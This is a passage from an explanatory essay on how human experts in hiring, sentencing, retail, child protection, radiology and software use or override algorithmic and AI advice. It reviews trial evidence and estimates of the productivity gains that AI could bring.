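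Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. This describes managers' habits, so it doesn't show that every exception was wrong. If a manager makes twenty exceptions and is right about five, a firm that banned exceptions would lose the five good hires along with the fifteen bad ones. The firms also didn't assign these habits at random, so a manager who often overrules the test may also be worse at training or keeping new staff. Comparing similar applicant pools does rule out weaker candidates as an explanation.

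### Judges with other goals

An override can look like a mistake because the record measures the wrong thing. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Those with low scores were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

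The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative received one. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing before and after the change, using defendants ineligible for the score as a control group. Judges imprisoned about as many people as before, and there was no reliable fall in reoffending. The judges also seemed to use the score less over time, which is the opposite of what happened with the radiologists. The judges may have decided it wasn't useful.

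Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Following every recommendation would have raised young people's chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame, so many of these overrides were probably deliberate. Counting them as prediction errors would exaggerate how badly the judges predict.

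In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that following the advice strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Data on reoffending can't show whether that would be an improvement. Bail decisions are easier to evaluate because, in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

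### Merchants and their forecasts

A retailer can measure how staff interventions affect profit by randomizing when staff may intervene. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could override an automated system's decisions. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but the effect varied by product. They raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

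This makes sense if an algorithm needs sales history to predict well. A part for a new car model has little history, and a merchant who talks to suppliers and garages may know that demand is about to rise. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the merchant has little to add. The retailer could therefore allow overrides only on growing products, which would be better than allowing all overrides or none.

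Merchants can also contribute by adjusting an algorithm's inputs. In a later experiment at a car-parts chain, merchants adjusted the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to set stock levels. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with using the algorithm without their adjustments.

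For example, a merchant who expects a surge in demand for a brake part might raise the part's sales forecast from 10 to 15. The algorithm then calculates the order from the new forecast, the storage cost and the profit per sale. The merchant adds what they know about demand without redoing the rest of the calculation. This could explain why adjusting the input helped when overriding the output had hurt, but these were separate experiments, so the products or merchants may also have differed.

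Kesavan and colleagues also warn that better forecasts don't always bring higher profits. An error of five units matters little for a cheap part that the shop can reorder tomorrow, but much more for a high-margin part that customers will buy elsewhere if the shop runs out. A retailer that recorded only forecast accuracy could misjudge which merchants' forecasts were worth keeping.

### Better decisions without more agreement

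In child protection, an algorithm seems to have helped even though workers didn't follow it more closely. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county with 4,681 children reported as possibly abused or neglected. Small teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the authorities and didn't take the new allegation into account.

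Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046).

The teams did not investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. They still paid attention to the tool, though agreement alone would not have shown it. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they chose different children to investigate. Investigators found an injured child in 6% of the investigated families without the score, and about five percentage points more often with it. The children the teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm, although that difference is less certain (p < 0.1).

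Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider whether the new allegation signalled a change. Notes from the meetings support this, as does the fact that nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases. A high score doesn't mean another visit would help. Many high-scoring families already had an open case, and within the past year investigators had visited 30% of the children with the highest score.

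The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well the algorithm would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. So the evidence that the score helped the workers is stronger than the evidence that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

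*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a similar tool in Northampton County, in a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who could see the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards. The score seems to have helped by directing attention to high-risk children, as its designers presumably intended, while in Colorado it helped less directly. Hospital records are a stronger measure of harm than new reports, since a report depends on somebody noticing and calling.

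Neither trial supports a general rule that experts' discretion is good or bad. The Colorado workers had the new allegation, which often mattered more than the family's history and which the algorithm lacked. Most of the bail judges also had extra information but used it badly.

### Loss of unaided skill

The record of decisions made with an AI doesn't show whether experts are getting worse at deciding without it. This matters when the system breaks down, and also when it is running, because an expert who has lost the skill can't catch its mistakes.

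The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

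Doctors who expect a machine to point out growths may search less actively when it is switched off. But the study is a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed could explain the result. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been rushed.

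The examinations done with the AI give some support to these objections. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they had previously found without it. Something else had probably changed, unless the AI was useless or the doctors' skills had declined too much for it to make up the difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change in attention seems more likely, and it might be easier to reverse.

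A stronger test would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres first and compare unaided examinations at all centres over the same months. A single hospital could run a simpler test by switching the AI off for a small random share of cases and tracking how well its experts do on them. This would reveal a decline in their unaided performance, though it can't rule out every cause other than the AI. It would also let the hospital keep comparing decisions made with and without the AI. For conditions where a missed diagnosis could be fatal, the hospital could use old scans with known results instead.

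### What to record

A hospital that wants to know whether its experts use an AI well should record the following:

- The expert's view before seeing the advice, at least for a random sample of cases.
- The advice exactly as the expert saw it, along with the version of the AI. If the supplier releases a better model, experts may start to agree with it more often without having changed their habits.
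- The final decision, including whether the expert disagreed with the AI's assessment or only with the action it recommended.
- The time taken. A quick acceptance may mean that the case was easy, so the hospital should compare times on similar cases before it concludes that anyone has stopped checking.
- The outcome, or a panel's verdict where the decision itself hides the outcome. The panel's sample has to include cases in which the expert and the AI agreed, because errors that they share never appear as overrides.

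## Estimating the productivity gain

Productivity is the value of what people produce compared with the time and money it takes. An accurate AI raises productivity only if experts correct some of their mistakes, spend less time on each case or stop handling some cases altogether. If a radiologist spends as long on every X-ray as before and reaches the same conclusions, even an AI that is right 99% of the time does not raise productivity.

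### The gain on one case

A hospital can estimate an AI's effect by adding up four amounts for the average case:

net gain = value of errors avoided + value of expert time saved − cost of checking the AI's output − cost of the tool

Suppose a missed disease costs $1,000 and a radiologist's time costs $3.60 a minute. An AI could prevent one missed disease in every hundred cases, which is worth $10 per case. It also drafts part of the written report, saving half a minute ($1.80). But checking its output takes a minute ($3.60), and the supplier charges $2 per case. The net gain per case is $10 + $1.80 − $3.60 − $2 = $6.20.

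This is the available gain, or what the AI would be worth if the radiologists used its advice as well as possible. If they ignore half of the warnings that would have prevented a miss, the errors avoided are worth only $5 and the net gain falls to $1.20. The hospital then realises 1.20/6.20, or 19%, of the available gain. Ignoring half of these warnings loses far more than half of the gain because the checking and the tool cost the same whether or not anyone acts on the advice. If the radiologists ignored more than 62% of these warnings, the hospital would lose money on the AI.

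The available gain also depends on which arrangements the hospital will consider. If it could let the AI settle easy cases alone, the available gain would be larger, and a hospital that used the AI only to assist staff would realise a smaller share of it.

### Chest X-rays

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes per patient, and their time cost about $3.60 a minute. Seeing the AI's predictions slowed them by about 4%, or 0.11 minutes, which costs about $0.40 per case. Accuracy did not improve on average, so the net loss was about $0.40 per case, with no charge for the AI's output.

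Allowing for the margin of error, the slowdown is between about 1 and 11 seconds, which costs $0.08 to $0.63. The value of errors avoided is much less certain. When radiologists worked alone, their mistakes about airspace opacity did as much harm as 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. If each missed diagnosis costs $1,000, that harm comes to $124 per case. Reducing it by 1% would be worth $1.24, three times the cost of the extra time, but the experiment was too small to detect a 1% change in either direction.

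On average, the radiologists' error did not fall when they had the AI's predictions. The researchers' estimates imply that a perfect reasoner with the same predictions would have reduced it by about 0.08, or roughly a third, averaged over all cases. Some of this improvement would come from correcting the radiologists' own miscalibrated probabilities, which doesn't require an AI.

Dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI would save an estimated $4.90 of radiologists' time per case and reduce the harm from mistakes. For a hospital that reads 100,000 chest X-rays a year, showing radiologists the AI's predictions on every case would cost about $40,000 in their time, while dividing the cases would save about $490,000. This saving assumes one question per X-ray, and that the hospital has other work for its radiologists or can pay them for fewer hours.

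### Mammography, where AI did save time

An early attempt to use computers in breast screening failed. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes how, in 2001, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists $7 more per mammogram to use software that marked suspicious areas for them to check. By 2010, they were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

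That software was much weaker than today's AI. It also saved no readings, because a radiologist still had to examine every mammogram. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, used AI risk scores to give most women one reading instead of the usual two. This is valuable because, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, breast radiologists are in short supply.

The 44% cut in reading workload lowered the average from two readings per woman to about 1.12, so only about one woman in eight had a second reading. The saving therefore doesn't require radiologists to read faster. If each reading had taken 4% longer, as in the X-ray experiment, 44% fewer readings would still have saved about 42% of the reading time.

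*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

Between screenings, 82 cancers appeared in the group with AI and 93 in the group without. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

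The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer cancers between screenings, but there were only 11 fewer. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval would mean only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or never caused symptoms. Finding a cancer that would have appeared later may save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms does harm for no benefit. This makes the extra detections much harder to value than the labour saving.

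### Software developers

For software, researchers have mostly measured how long tasks take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

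Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to shorten the tasks by 24%, and even after finishing, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

AI use was optional on the tasks where it was allowed, so the developers could have avoided the loss by not using it whenever it would slow them down. They evidently couldn't tell when it would, although they predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest. A developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken.

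Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote instructions for the AI, waited for it (4% of their time), and reviewed or cleaned up its output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI slowed these developers partly because they already knew their projects well, and that it could still have helped people working on small or unfamiliar projects.

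The AI tools in that trial are now far out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to another 50 of equal length. The true saving is 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back 30 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will show a saving of only 14%.

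*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in the same data. The average speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were presumably more likely to hold back these tasks.

In the second trial, it was also hard to tell how long each task had taken, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

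### Why people misjudge the time they save

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers can be honest. Suppose a researcher uses AI to produce in one week what would otherwise have taken three. If part of that work is an attractive but unimportant display of the data, which the researcher would never have made by hand, the week's work may be worth only one and a half ordinary weeks. An employer counting completed tasks would see productivity triple, although most of the increase came from work that hardly anyone needed.

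The reports of value may also be too high. Respondents recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also checked the most extreme answers and concluded that respondents had overstated the gain in the two cases where it could see the finished work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

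METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. In this pilot, everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves compared with working without AI. Because a program's running time is easy to measure, participants also got clearer feedback on the AI's work than people get in most professional tasks.

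### Why faster work may not mean more output

Even a real saving on one task may do little for a company's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks on their own, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often.

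Suppose a team writes 30 changes a week and has time to review 36. If AI doubles the number it writes to 60, the team can release only 36, an increase of 20%. If each review also takes 20% longer, the team can review only 30 and releases no more than before. It would then benefit only if it moved people from writing to reviewing. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software.

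The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune, argues that productivity gains from any technology require other investments, better skills and changes to how a company is organised. In a hospital, this could mean changing who reads which scans, as the Swedish trial did, instead of giving every radiologist another number to look at.

### Estimates for the whole economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect within ten years, 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, 14.4%. This gave a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the available trials covered easy-to-learn tasks, and he expected smaller gains on hard-to-learn ones, where the right decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success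 to learn from. Diagnosis and bail decisions fit that description well. His figures are now mostly of historical interest because AI can do far more than it could when he chose them.

Later estimates make different assumptions about how well people use AI. In early 2025, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming drew on a survey in which workers using generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4% of hours, from which they estimated a productivity gain of about 1.1%. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt such self-reported savings.

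In November 2025, Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate how long the tasks in a sample of conversations would have taken without AI. It concluded that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. The estimate left out the time people spend checking and correcting the answers after the conversation ends. In January 2026, Anthropic accounted for tasks that Claude failed, which lowered the estimate to roughly one percentage point a year.

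An estimate based on what AI can do is too high if people realise only part of the available gain. Suppose AI could cut costs by 30% on a fifth of the economy's work. The available gain is 0.20 × 30% = 6%. If organisations use AI for only half of that work, and realise 60% of the gain where they do, the actual gain is 6% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8%. Spread over ten years, the gain is less than 0.2% a year instead of nearly 0.6%.

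Economists shouldn't reduce an estimate twice for the losses from ignoring good AI advice and accepting bad advice. Acemoglu took his cost savings from trials that measured what workers produced with AI, so his figure already includes these losses. Anthropic's first estimate included hardly any of them.

Workers also use AI for less of their work than they could. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey from late 2025 in which 21% of US workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. They also report that labour-market data showed little sign of the expected shift in human work from producing things to specifying and checking them.

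### Better models and the cost of neglect

A better model offers a larger potential gain, so people can lose more through the same habits. In the fact-checking estimates, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubles the accuracy lost by letting people make every decision, even though they would realise a slightly larger share of the available gain (79% instead of 76%). On this view, teaching experts to use advice well becomes more valuable every year as models improve.

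Better models also make it easier to do without the expert. Once the AI alone is more accurate than the expert with AI, an organisation can avoid the loss from neglected advice by letting the AI decide. Training experts to use advice would help only while they could still improve on the AI's decisions, and any loss of unaided skill would shorten that period.

Which view is right for a given job depends largely on whether an organisation is allowed to automate it. A fact-checking website could let the AI settle most statements now. A court or hospital may have to keep a person in charge long after the AI has become more accurate than that person, and the productivity lost to neglect would then keep growing. When it is expensive to find out whether the AI is right, as with much legal and medical advice, an organisation may also keep paying for expert checks because it can't show they are unnecessary.

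### The demand for radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Works in Progress reports that US diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at a record high. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is likely to grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

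A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, although those who neither teach nor perform procedures probably spend more. At 36%, if AI halved the reading time, it would free about 18% of the working day. The same staff could then handle about 22% more scans, assuming their other work grew in proportion to the number of scans.

Whether the hospital then needs fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order. If orders rise by 10%, it needs about 10% fewer radiologists, but if they rise by 30%, it needs about 7% more. Something like the second case happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Results arrived sooner, so doctors ordered scans in more situations. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. In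 the US, the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. US regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Many malpractice policies cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. These rules leave most hospitals using AI to assist radiologists, who can waste its advice by neglecting it.

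Strong demand for radiologists doesn't show whether AI has made them more productive. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used any AI, and an ageing population would need more scans anyway. A better test would compare hospitals that adopted AI with similar ones that hadn't yet, measuring both the scans completed per hour of radiologists' work and the diseases missed.
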